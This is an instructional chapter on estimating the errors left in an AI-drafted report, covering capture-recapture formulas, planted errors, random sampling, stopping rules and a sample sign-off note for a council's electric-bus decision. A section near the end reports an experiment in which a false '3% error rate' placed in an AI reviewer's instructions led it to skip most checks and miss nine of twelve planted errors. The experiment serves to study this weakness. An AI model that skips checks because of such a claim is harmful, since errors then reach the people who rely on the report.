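Once Dev has merged the reviewers' lists, he knows how many errors they found but not how many they all missed. He can estimate the number of missed errors by comparing the lists, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by checking a random sample of the claims. Each method can underestimate the number, for different reasons.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

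Suppose Ana finds 24 errors and Ben, working independently, finds 20. Twelve errors are on both lists, so Ana found 60% of Ben's errors. If she also found 60% of the errors Ben missed, her 24 errors are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together they found 32 (24 + 20 − 12), which leaves 8 that neither found.

Polya (1976) derived the general formula in *Probabilities in Proofreading*. A text contains M errors, and two readers have probabilities p and q of noticing any one of them. On average, the readers find Mp and Mq errors and, if their chances are independent, both notice the same Mpq errors. Call the actual counts A, B and C. Then AB/C is roughly (Mp × Mq)/Mpq, which equals M. Subtracting the errors found gives an estimate of the errors neither reader found, (A − C)(B − C)/C, or 12 × 8/12 = 8 in the example.

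Ecologists count animals in the same way. They catch and mark some deer, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Statisticians therefore call the method capture-recapture. The cosmologist John Barrow had to work out the proofreading version in his doctoral examination in 1977. Barrow (2003) recalls in *Outer space* that one examiner had found 32 typing errors in his thesis and the other 23, including 16 that both had found. He estimated that both had missed another seven.

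Pólya did not prove how close the estimate would be. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2026) proves that the estimate gets proportionately closer to the truth as the number of errors grows, but the theorem's guarantee is too weak to help with an ordinary report. With catch rates of 60% and 50%, a text would need about 4,100 errors before the theorem guaranteed an estimate within 50% of the truth 95% of the time.

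The formula is usually much more accurate than in this worst case, but its estimates are still erratic when the counts are small. If Ana and Ben had 10 errors in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 14 missed errors. With 14 in common, it would be about four. When a report has 40 errors and the lists contain 24 and 20, the overlap will differ from 12 by at least two about a third of the time by chance alone. Dev should therefore give the owner a range, which is more informative than a single figure. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer ranges for the same reason in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

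Before calculating the estimate, Dev also has to remove false alarms from both lists and match comments that describe the same error in different words. False alarms inflate the estimate because two reviewers seldom raise the same one. Four false alarms on each list would raise the estimated total from 40 to 56 (28 × 24/12). Missing a match would also make the estimate too high.

### Why the overlap usually gives too low a figure

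The bigger problem is that some errors are hard for every reviewer to find. In the example of 60 easy and 40 hard errors, each reviewer finds 46 on average. On average, both reviewers find 29.8 of the same errors, of which 29.4 are easy. The formula gives 46 × 46/29.8, or about 71 errors instead of 100.

This is the same wrong answer the owner got from two successive readings, because both calculations use the same information. The errors that appear on both lists are the ones a second reader would have found again if the owner had not corrected them.

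Dev could apply the formula to each type of error separately, as Tierney suggested for repeated readings. On average, the easy errors give 42 × 42/29.4 = 60 and the hard ones give 4 × 4/0.4 = 40, which add up to the right total. But with an average overlap of only 0.4, the reviewers have no hard errors in common 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and then the formula divides by zero. If both reviewers find wrong figures but none in common, for example, there may be many more, but Dev can't estimate how many.

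The formula can also give too high an estimate if the reviewers have different strengths. In the earlier example, one reviewer is better at figures and the other at arguments. Each would find 50 of the 100 errors, but they would have only 21 in common, so the formula gives 119. Ben recalculated figures and Carmen made notes on the arguments, so Dev can compare their results only on the claims they both traced.

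### Using several reviewers

With more reviewers, Dev can also count the errors that only one person found (f₁) and those that exactly two people found (f₂). If many errors are on only one list, there are probably others that nobody found. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) analyses it. The formula estimates the number missed as f₁²/(2f₂). If 18 errors are on one list and 9 are on two, the estimate is 18²/(2 × 9), or at least 18 missed errors.

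The formula can be derived by supposing that many reviewers read a report and that each has a small chance of noticing any given error. If an average of m reviewers find an error, the chance that nobody finds it is e⁻ᵐ, the chance that exactly one does is me⁻ᵐ, and the chance that exactly two do is m²e⁻ᵐ/2. Squaring the chance for one reviewer and dividing by twice the chance for two gives the chance for none. When some errors are harder to find than others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number missed is larger than the formula gives. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, although chance variation can push it above the true number in a particular report.

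The bound of 18 suits a large panel. For k reviewers, the same argument gives a bound (k − 1)/k times as large, which is 14.4 for five reviewers and 12 for three. For two equally good reviewers, this bound equals the estimate from Pólya's formula.

In the 60/40 example, five independent reviewers would find about 76 of the 100 errors and miss 24. About 15 of the 76 would be found by only one reviewer and 11 by exactly two. A formula that assumes every error is equally hard to find would give an estimate of only one remaining error. Chao's lower bound, adjusted for five reviewers, is eight. This is much closer to 24, but an owner who read "at least eight" as "about eight" would still expect only a third of the errors that remain.

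*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested these methods on requirements documents from the NASA reading experiments. Two of the documents, 16 and 17 pages long, contained 27 and 29 known defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team from the available inspectors and compared each team's estimate with the known total. Earlier researchers who applied them to inspections did not know the total, so they had to ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

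The median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use, and even the best method for teams of three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5–16%. Chao's estimates were the closest on average but were occasionally far too high. With five inspectors, one version of his method also failed about 5% of the time because no defect appeared on exactly two inspectors' lists.

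Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife for teams of four or five. In its simplest form, it estimates the number of missed errors as (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of k reviewers found. This would give about 12 missed errors in the 60/40 example, half the true number. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the same method, but that the field still needed experience of using it in practice.

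The 5–16% error is relative to the total number of errors, so an estimate of how many remain can be off by a larger percentage. Suppose a report has 40 errors and the reviewers find 30. An estimate of 36 in total is 10% too low, but it implies that 6 errors remain instead of 10, which is 40% too low. The NASA results may also make the methods look more accurate than they are. Developers discovered the defects in two of the documents during later work, so there may have been others that nobody found.

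If the estimates are usually too low, they can be raised by the average shortfall in past inspections. Briand and colleagues found theoretical limits to this correction in *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), and the data confirmed them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had more success in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* with a filter that splits errors into groups, such as those that only one person found and the rest. The filter uses past results to correct the estimate, so it won't help an organisation with its first report.

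Comparing lists (capture-recapture) is still better than fitting a curve to the number of errors found. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that curve-fitting was less accurate in software inspections.

### Planting known errors

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known errors in a program before testing it. Suppose the owner of a report plants 20 errors in it, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real errors. They caught 60% of the planted errors. If they also caught 60% of the real ones, the report had 50 real errors (30/0.6), and 20 of those remain.

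This method uses Pólya's formula with the planted errors as one of the lists. The owner knows everything on that list, so one reviewer is enough. It also measures the catch rate directly, and reviewers can use that rate on later reports. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Planted errors that are too easy to find make the estimate too low. Suppose the reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and found 30 real ones. If they also caught 60% of the real errors, there were 50 in total and 20 remain. But if they caught only 40% of the real errors, there were 75 and 45 remain. Briand and colleagues cite a software reliability textbook for the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Litvak's first set of planted errors was also too easy.

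Planted errors can be made harder to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Some planted errors were very hard to find, and so were some of the programmers' own mistakes. The researchers took this as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally hard to find overall. But errors of the same type still varied a lot in difficulty, so 20 planted wrong figures may not be as hard to find as the real ones.

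The best source of realistic errors is probably a list of mistakes that reviewers missed in earlier reports. The owner can plant similar ones, for example by citing a real page that doesn't support the claim or giving last year's rate for a grant. The planted errors should include all six kinds, in roughly the proportions that the organisation usually finds. They will still under-represent errors that nobody has discovered.

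Twenty planted errors also give only a rough catch rate. If reviewers find 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 36% to 81%. Having found 30 real errors, they would have missed about 7 at a catch rate of 81%, and about 53 at 36%. The owner could narrow the range by planting more errors, but a report with 100 planted errors would be very unlike an ordinary one. Reviewers who keep finding errors may also become more alert. The estimate for this report still holds if that helps them find planted and real errors equally, but the catch rate may be too high to apply to the next report.

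After the review, the owner has to remove every planted error. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a standard guide to software engineering: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". In the example, the reviewers missed eight planted errors that are still in the reviewed copy, so another reading is a poor way to find them.

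Planting errors in a separate test copy is safer than planting them in the original. The owner records each planted error and the wording it replaced, then transfers the real corrections to the original one at a time. Transferring them all at once could carry over a planted error or a change that depends on one. For example, if the owner had changed the number of buses from 30 to 35, a reviewer might have changed a correct total to match. Comparing the final version with the original shows whether it contains any unrecorded changes. The owner should then delete the test copy so that nobody quotes from it.

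Planting an error can also correct a real one, as occasionally happened in the experiment with 17 programs. Somebody who changes a figure at random in a report could do the same, so the owner should check each passage against its source before altering it.

### Checking a random sample

Random sampling estimates how many claims are wrong without relying on which errors readers happen to notice. Suppose a report has 200 claims. The reviewer picks 60 at random, traces each one to its source, and finds none wrong. The report may still contain up to 8 wrong claims, at 95% confidence.

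The "rule of three" is a quick way to get an upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without any deaths or complications. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit for how often it happens is about 3/n. If a check of 60 claims finds no errors, the limit is 5%, or 10 wrong claims in 200.

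The rule follows from the probability that a sample contains no errors. If a share w of claims is wrong, that probability is (1 − w)ⁿ for a sample of n claims. Setting it to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − w) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small w, ln(1 − w) is close to −w, so w is about 3/n.

The exact limit is 8 instead of 10 because the reviewer has checked 30% of the report and knows that those claims are sound. If 8 of the 200 claims were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them 5.4% of the time. If 9 were wrong, it would miss them all only 3.7% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff for a 95% limit.

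This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. A reviewer who checks only whether links work could pass 60 claims and learn almost nothing about whether they are true. For a similar reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug trial found no side effects to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Vets have the same problem when they test part of a group of animals for a disease and the test misses some cases. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives a formula that combines the chance of sampling an infected animal with the chance that the test detects it. For the 200 claims, the formula raises the limit from 8 to 10 if the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong claims in the sample, and to 14 if they catch 60%. Some of those 14 could be claims the reviewer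 has approved.

The claims in the sample also have to be picked individually at random. Checking ten claims on each of six pages takes less time, but the formula no longer holds, because errors may cluster on pages that draw on the same bad source. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns about the same mistake in sampling animals, which live in herds and catch diseases from each other. A sample of a report's claims also can't be used to estimate how much the report leaves out.

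The estimate is simpler if the reviewer finds some errors. Three wrong claims in 60 is 5%, which suggests about 10 in the whole report, 7 of them among the 140 unchecked claims. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the claims they check, the estimate for the whole report rises to about 17 (10 divided by 0.6).

### A limit is not a best guess

The limit of 8 means that a clean sample would be unlikely if more than 8 claims were wrong. It doesn't mean that 8 are probably wrong. If the owner thought every error rate was equally likely before the check, and then found all 60 sampled claims sound, they would expect about two wrong claims among the other 140.

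The difference matters when the owner calculates the cost of using the report. If each wrong claim costs £10,000 on average, two would cost £20,000 and eight £80,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper limit to be conservative can backfire in calculations like this. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem with drugs, where the rule of three can make a side effect look more common than it is when no trial participant had it.

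The estimate of two depends on the owner's starting assumption, and another conventional choice would halve it. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends using whatever relevant information is available instead. If 5% of the claims in the same AI tool's last ten reports were wrong, that rate is a better starting point than an assumption that ignores those reports. The owner should also report the upper limit, since the next report may be worse than the last ten.

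Adding up the limits for several reports exaggerates the problem further. Suppose reviewers check 60 of 200 claims in each of ten reports and find nothing wrong. Adding the ten limits would give 80 wrong claims, but calculating one limit for all 2,000 claims gives only 8. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same point about combining risks, since they are very unlikely to all be at their upper limits. The pooled limit doesn't show how the errors are distributed, so as many as eight could be in one report.

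### Choosing a method

The table compares the three methods. The sampling times use the earlier figures of 8 minutes for a quick trace and 25 minutes for a specialist's check, and the time for planting errors is a guess.

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Usual mistake | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing lists | An hour or two of matching, if independent reviews already exist | Errors are equally hard to find, and reviewers miss them independently | Too low | A minimum for one report with at least four reviewers |
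| Planting errors | About 5 hours to write 20 errors, plus removal | Planted errors are as hard to find as real ones | Too low | Measuring reviewers' catch rates over many reports |
| Random sampling | 8–25 hours for 60 claims | The reviewer recognises a wrong claim | Limit too low if the reviewer misses errors, but too high as a best guess | One important report, or a regular audit |

For one report, random sampling is the most trustworthy method if the owner can have a large enough sample checked. As long as the reviewer traces the claims properly, it requires no assumption about how hard different errors are to find. A small sample gives little information. In the council's review, Ana traces 10 claims chosen at random from those that aren't on the list of important ones. If the report has 200 claims, 182 are not on that list. Even if all 10 are sound, up to 45 of those 182 could be wrong.

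Dev can't learn much from comparing the lists either. His three reviewers are too few by Briand and colleagues' standard, and each pair has only six claims in common. The 18 shared claims may contain only half a dozen errors in total, so one more or one fewer match between lists would change the estimate greatly. He should still look at the overlap, because if most of the errors are on only one list, he has good reason to suspect that others are on none.

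An organisation that checks many reports can pool its results. It could plant five errors in each of ten reports, which gives 50 planted errors without overloading any one report. If a reviewer finds 30 of them, their catch rate is about 60%, and the 95% range narrows to about 45–74%. The organisation could also combine the matched errors from every report and apply the overlap formula to each type of error, which would make it more likely that some hard errors appear on two lists.

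*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows how to estimate the average number of errors per report from two reviewers' counts over a long series of reports, without matching individual errors. Both reviewers tend to find more errors in reports that contain more, so their counts rise and fall together. The average number of errors per report is the product of the two average counts divided by their covariance, which measures how much the counts vary together. If the reviewers find an average of 4 and 7 errors and the covariance is 2.8, the average report contains 10 errors (4 × 7/2.8). One reviewer's counts aren't enough, because the same counts could result from a few errors and a high catch rate or many errors and a low one.

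This takes a lot of reports. In simulations with 100 items and a true average of 10 defects, the simple formula's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5, which a more complicated method reduced to 1.3. Both methods assume that the number of errors varies only by chance around the same average. If some reports are much longer or worse than others, the reviewers' counts are more strongly correlated and the simple formula's estimate is too low. With an average of 10 errors and a variance of 20, it would estimate 5. Matching the errors on two lists is therefore the better method for an organisation that can do it.

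Dev can also check one method's estimate against another's. Suppose Ana and Ben's lists give an estimate of 8 remaining errors. After the owner corrects the 32 they found, somebody traces 60 of the report's 200 claims, chosen at random, and finds 6 wrong, which suggests that about 20 of the 200 are wrong. If only 8 were wrong, a sample of 60 would include 6 or more of them about 1% of the time, so Dev should use the sample's estimate instead.

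## Deciding when to stop checking and whether to use the report

Whether to keep checking a report depends on the estimated number of errors left, how much work another pass takes, and how much harm a missed error does. In the 1980s, statisticians worked out how to weigh that work against that harm in proofreading.

### When another pass costs more than it saves

Suppose each pass takes C₁ hours and each missed error wastes C₂ hours later. The owner should stop once they expect the next pass to find C₁/C₂ new errors or fewer, because it would then save no more time than it takes.

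Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky (1982) applied this rule to texts whose number of errors varies randomly around a known average, λ. If each pass finds each remaining error with probability p, the next pass after n passes will find an average of λp(1 − p)ⁿ errors. An owner who knew λ and p could therefore calculate the best number of passes before checking began. Chow and Schechner (1985), in *On stopping rules in proofreading*, corrected some of the 1982 results, but *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that the rule holds in this case.

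Tierney showed that the 1982 rule works for errors of unequal difficulty if the owner uses their average expected yield. Ferguson and Hardwick's later version, in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, also allows errors to differ in the harm they do and the detection probability to change from pass to pass. The 60/40 example needs this later version. The table applies it to a case where a pass takes four hours and each escaped error loses the owner two hours, so the owner should stop when the expected yield drops to two errors.

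| Passes completed | Expected yield of the next pass | Errors left | Hours spent reading | Hours lost to escaped errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 37.8 | 8 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 26.7 | 16 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 21.3 | 24 | 42.6 | 66.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 19.1 | 28 | 38.3 | 66.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 17.2 | 32 | 34.4 | 66.4 |

The owner stops after seven passes, with about 19 errors left. The rule shows only when more reading would waste time, so the owner still has to decide whether a report with that many errors is fit to use.

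The total time barely changes between six passes and eight, so the exact stopping point hardly matters. The time lost to each escaped error matters far more. If each one took up 20 hours instead of two, the owner should continue for 29 passes, which would leave about two errors.

An owner who stuck to the simple model's estimate from the first two passes would stop after the fourth pass. That would be only about three hours worse than the best choice, but the owner might tell the decision-makers that one error was left when 27 were.

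The rule also covers only the next pass. That is enough if expected yields keep falling, but you can stop too early if a later reviewer would find more than the next one. It makes more sense to compare every available method. After seven readings, another reading isn't worthwhile, but 10 hours of tracing sources would save about 23 hours if it caught 60% of the 19 remaining errors (11 or 12).

### What an escaped error costs

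To estimate C₂, volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders guessed that an error in a published book takes up 47 minutes of people's time, mostly in writing and answering the complaint. A proofreader working at the usual speed could check about 7,050 words in that time, so another round would be worthwhile if it found at least one error per 7,050 words. The volunteers called these estimates anecdotal, and the 47 minutes don't include any harm to readers who believe the error.

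In a report, that harm is usually the main loss, and it varies greatly between claims. The wrong claim about passengers' preferences might embarrass the council a little, while the missing chargers would leave it with an unplanned bill of £1.5m. An average loss is therefore a poor guide for the claims that matter most.

The owner can apply the same reasoning to one claim at a time. If a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and tracing catches 60% of errors, tracing it has a 3% chance of finding an error. At 25 minutes a claim, tracing is worthwhile if the error would waste more than about 14 hours (25 minutes divided by 0.03). Any claim that could reverse the council's decision is easily worth tracing.

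The person who decides when to stop checking may not be the one harmed by the errors that remain. *Collective Proofreading and the Optimal Voting Rule* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2022) models a committee whose members bear different shares of the work of checking and the harm from missed errors. The members therefore want to stop at different times, and a majority vote can end the checking too early or too late.

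Suppose a manager's budget covers all the reading in the 60/40 example but only a quarter of the cost of missed errors. The manager would stop after two passes, leaving 38 errors instead of 19. It is better to let the person who bears the consequences of the decision set the amount of checking, or at least to pay for the checking from that person's budget.

### Lijo's model of checking

The proofreading rule measures checking in whole passes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead considers how many minutes someone should spend checking one AI draft. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher who works on AI software and says that Anthropic's Claude helped with the analysis, experiment and writing.

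In the model, a draft contains a defect with probability q. If it does, finding the defect takes an average of κ minutes. The search time follows an exponential distribution, so a worker who hasn't found the defect yet is just as likely to find it in the next minute as in the first. After V minutes, the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5, that chance is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15.

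Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and a defect that escapes takes up c minutes later, often somebody else's. Finding a defect therefore saves c − R minutes. At the start, each minute of checking has about a q/κ chance of finding one, so it saves an average of q(c − R)/κ minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if that average is more than one minute, so q must be above κ/(c − R). Lijo gives an example in which κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, or 10 hours, which makes the threshold 5/590, or about 0.85%.

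If more than 0.85% of drafts are defective, the worker should keep checking until the chance that a defect escapes falls to 0.85%. This takes κ × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, so checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. The table applies the formula to four error rates. In the last two columns, the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value.

| Drafts with a defect | Minutes of checking, accurate belief | Defects that escape | Minutes of checking, belief ten times too low | Defects that escape |
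|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

The second and third columns show that when the error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the worker saves 17 minutes a draft, but just as many defects escape. In this model, a better AI system speeds up the work without changing its quality, until the system is so good that nobody needs to check it. Making checking easier does reduce escaped defects. For example, if supplying the source passages halved the average search time, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%.

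Over-trust loses more time than it saves. When 10% or 30% of drafts have a defect, the over-trusting worker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft. But the extra defects that escape lead to an average loss of 46 minutes per draft, so the net loss is about 33.5 minutes. A worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, as long as they still check something. Overestimating it by a factor of ten loses only about seven minutes, much less than underestimating it by the same factor.

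The model also shows how much evidence someone needs before they stop checking an AI tool's drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of 10, they would need about 3,600 error-free drafts. Few organisations have audited that many reports of one kind, so most lack good grounds for using them unchecked.

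### What fails without the assumptions

These results assume that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairing it creates no new ones, and that checking produces no false alarms. They also assume that the worker knows the error rate (or has a definite wrong belief about it), decides in advance how long to check, and treats later costs as their own.

Lijo also tested search times that aren't exponentially distributed. With these, checking time no longer grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of defects that escape no longer stays constant. But over-trusting workers were still faster and less accurate in 11 of his 12 comparisons, and in the other they were neither slower nor more accurate. He proves that over-trust can't reduce the number of escaped defects, whatever the distribution of search times.

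He also considered workers who stop checking at the first defect they find. The escape rate is then 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more defects get through when the AI system produces fewer defective drafts.

A long report breaks the model's assumptions more seriously. It may have dozens of errors of unequal difficulty, so a reviewer who has found nothing for an hour is less likely to find an error in the next minute than in the first. The model also leaves out errors that the reviewer can't recognise. The 0.85% threshold therefore shouldn't become a standard for reports. The more useful lessons are that the right amount of checking depends on the stakes, and that an organisation should measure a tool's error rate before relying on that rate to save time.

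The assumption that reviewers take missed errors into account may be the least realistic for people. A reviewer who never hears about the errors they missed has little reason to consider them, and under the model such a reviewer will check very little.

### An AI reviewer with false information

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. Under Claude's instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27/600 minutes).

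In one test, 30% of the 40 briefs were wrong. When the reviewer was told the true rate in its instructions, it corrected all 12 errors. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and missed nine of the 12 errors. Checking took about 21 minutes less per brief with the false rate, but the missed errors led to an average loss of 135 minutes per brief.

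The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed the error, so its failures came from not looking. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a reasonable response to its instructions, because the 3% it was given is below the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile, but the fault was in that number. The result is still a useful warning, because a line such as "this tool is 97% accurate" in an AI checker's instructions could make it skip most of its checks.

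The model's prediction that effort would increase gradually was less accurate. When the instructions gave the true error rate, average checking rose with that rate, but in 96% of reviews the AI looked up either none or all of the nine lines. The experiment was also limited to one AI model as the reviewer, simple planted errors and a search that nine lookups could complete.

It doesn't test people. Experiments on automation bias show that people also check less when they trust a machine, but nobody has given human reviewers the same long report, told them different error rates for it, and counted the errors they missed.

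### Use it, restrict it, return it or redo it

When checking stops, the owner can use the whole report, use only the parts that reviewers have checked, send it back to whoever wrote it, or have somebody redo the analysis.

Using the whole report is reasonable if the claims that the decision depends on have passed source tracing, nothing important is missing, and the errors that probably remain would not change the decision. To test the last condition, the owner can work out how wrong each important figure would have to be to reverse the decision. A figure that could be off by half without reversing it needs less checking than one that would reverse it if off by 5%.

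The council's report fails this test, but the council can still use part of it. The corrected payback period is over the eight-year limit, and nobody has found a real source for the claim about battery life. Shorter-lived batteries would only make the buses a worse investment, so the council can decide against buying the buses without verifying that claim. It does need to be sure of the chargers' cost, because the payback period would fall to eight years if they cost £0.9m instead of £1.5m.

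Restricting the use of a report to its checked claims works only if people respect the restriction. If the full document stays on a shared drive, somebody may quote an unchecked chapter a year later to support a different argument. The owner should put the checked claims in a short separate document and mark the original as unverified.

Sending a report back makes sense when the author has the sources and can fix the cause of the errors. The owner should ask the author to correct the listed errors, explain how each kind arose, look for others like it, and supply the passage that supports each important claim. A reviewer should then trace a new random sample of claims to their sources, since the author already knows which claims were in the old one.

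Redoing the analysis is the best choice if the report answers the wrong question, uses unsuitable data or depends on a method that nobody can reconstruct. It can also be faster. If tracing every claim in a report would take 83 hours, and a competent analyst could redo the work in 60 while recording the source for each claim, redoing it would be a better use of time than repairing the old report. The new analysis needs checking too, but that takes less time when the sources are already attached.

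The owner also has to consider the deadline. If the council had to order buses by Friday, returning the report would mean deciding without it. That may be better than relying on a bad report, but the owner should say openly that the decision was made without analysis.

### Errors as evidence about the process

Correcting the errors found may not be enough, because each one is also evidence about how the report was produced. An invented source shows that nobody opened that source before the report went out. The same people and tools probably handled the other footnotes, so deleting the invented one leaves the rest in doubt.

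Western Australia's experience with Deloitte supports this argument. The invented references and the wrong cost totals may have had different causes, but the invented references were a good reason to check the totals before ordering a corrected version.

The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, similarly requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of any error they find in a sample. They may treat an error as a one-off, or "anomaly", only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with further evidence. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the equivalent Irish standard, defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the whole set.

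Whether finding errors should make the owner expect more of them depends on what the owner already knows. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) gives the mathematics for fish left in a lake. The table applies its formulas to a report that the owner expects to contain 20 errors, checked by a reviewer who catches half. In the last column, the owner knows that reports average 20 errors but not whether a good or bad process produced this one.

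| Errors found | Expected errors left if the total is exactly 20 | If the process is known to average 20 | If the quality of the process is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

If the owner knows the total number of errors, each one found leaves one fewer to find. Owners know the total for planted errors but almost never for real ones. If the process that produced the report is well understood, the owner can't use the number found to estimate the number left. If the quality of the process is unknown, finding many errors suggests that many remain. The figures in the last column assume that the average error count varies widely between processes (a standard deviation of 14). If it varied less, the figures would be closer to 10.

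An AI draft from an unfamiliar tool or supplier belongs in the last column. The argument from process therefore holds for most of the reports that cause trouble, but it has limits.

Even careful suppliers make some mistakes, so a single ordinary error is weak evidence that a supplier is careless. Suppose careful suppliers get 2% of claims wrong, careless ones get 20% wrong, and the owner thinks a new supplier is equally likely to be either. If a random sample of ten claims contains one error, the probability that the supplier is careless rises only from 50% to 62%. With two errors, it rises to 95%.

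The kind of error also matters. If careful suppliers invent a source for one claim in 1,000 and careless ones for one in 20, a single invented source in the sample raises the probability that the supplier is careless to 97%. An invented source therefore warrants an investigation rather than just the correction a mistyped date would need.

The argument also fails if the error's cause could not have affected other claims. For example, if the grant fell the day after the author finished the report, the author's method was sound when they used it. The owner should still check whether other prices or rules have changed since then.

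Finally, a bad process matters less for claims that reviewers have checked directly. If Ben has recalculated every total, it doesn't matter whether a careless person or an unreliable tool produced them. So the council can use its corrected figures even though the original report had an invented source. It should still doubt the claims that nobody has traced.

### A model sign-off note

A sign-off note should show someone who wasn't involved which claims they can rely on. "Reviewed for accuracy" could describe a quick proofread or the 28 hours that Ana, Ben and Carmen spent on the council's report. The note below specifies what each person did and what nobody did. It also lists the conditions that would reopen the decision, so that people don't keep relying on it after the facts have changed.

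| Entry | The council's note |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace 30 diesel buses with electric ones. We will buy them if they recover their extra cost within eight years. |
| Document | Electric bus report, version 2. An AI tool wrote the draft. Dev has the prompts and source files. |
| What we checked, and how | Before opening the report, Ana, Ben and Carmen each listed what it should cover. Two of them independently traced each of the 18 claims that could change the decision and copied out the supporting passages. Ana traced 10 of the other 182 claims, chosen at random. Ben recalculated every total. Carmen read the whole report and wrote out the argument for each conclusion. |
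| Use of AI in checking | An AI checker compared the draft with the grant page and the supplier's quotation. A person tested each of its flags against the source. |
| What we found | The grant is 40%, not 75%. The yearly saving is £450,000, not £540,000. The paper on battery life does not exist. The report leaves out chargers, which would cost about £1.5m. |
| Corrected result | The buses take 9.3 years to recover their extra cost. The report gave about two. |
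| What we did not check | The other 172 claims, including the one about passengers' preferences. We have only one estimate for the chargers. We did not test whether the savings would last if electricity prices rose. |
| Errors that may remain | Ana found no errors in her 10 claims, but up to 45 of the 182 could still be wrong (95% confidence, if she would have recognised any error). |
| How to use the report | Use only the 18 traced claims, as corrected, and leave out the one about battery life. Do not quote the rest. |
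| What would reopen the decision | Chargers for £0.9m or less, or a grant of at least 54%. We would then need a real source for battery life. |
| Signed | Dev, who coordinated the review, and the head of transport, who is responsible for the decision. |
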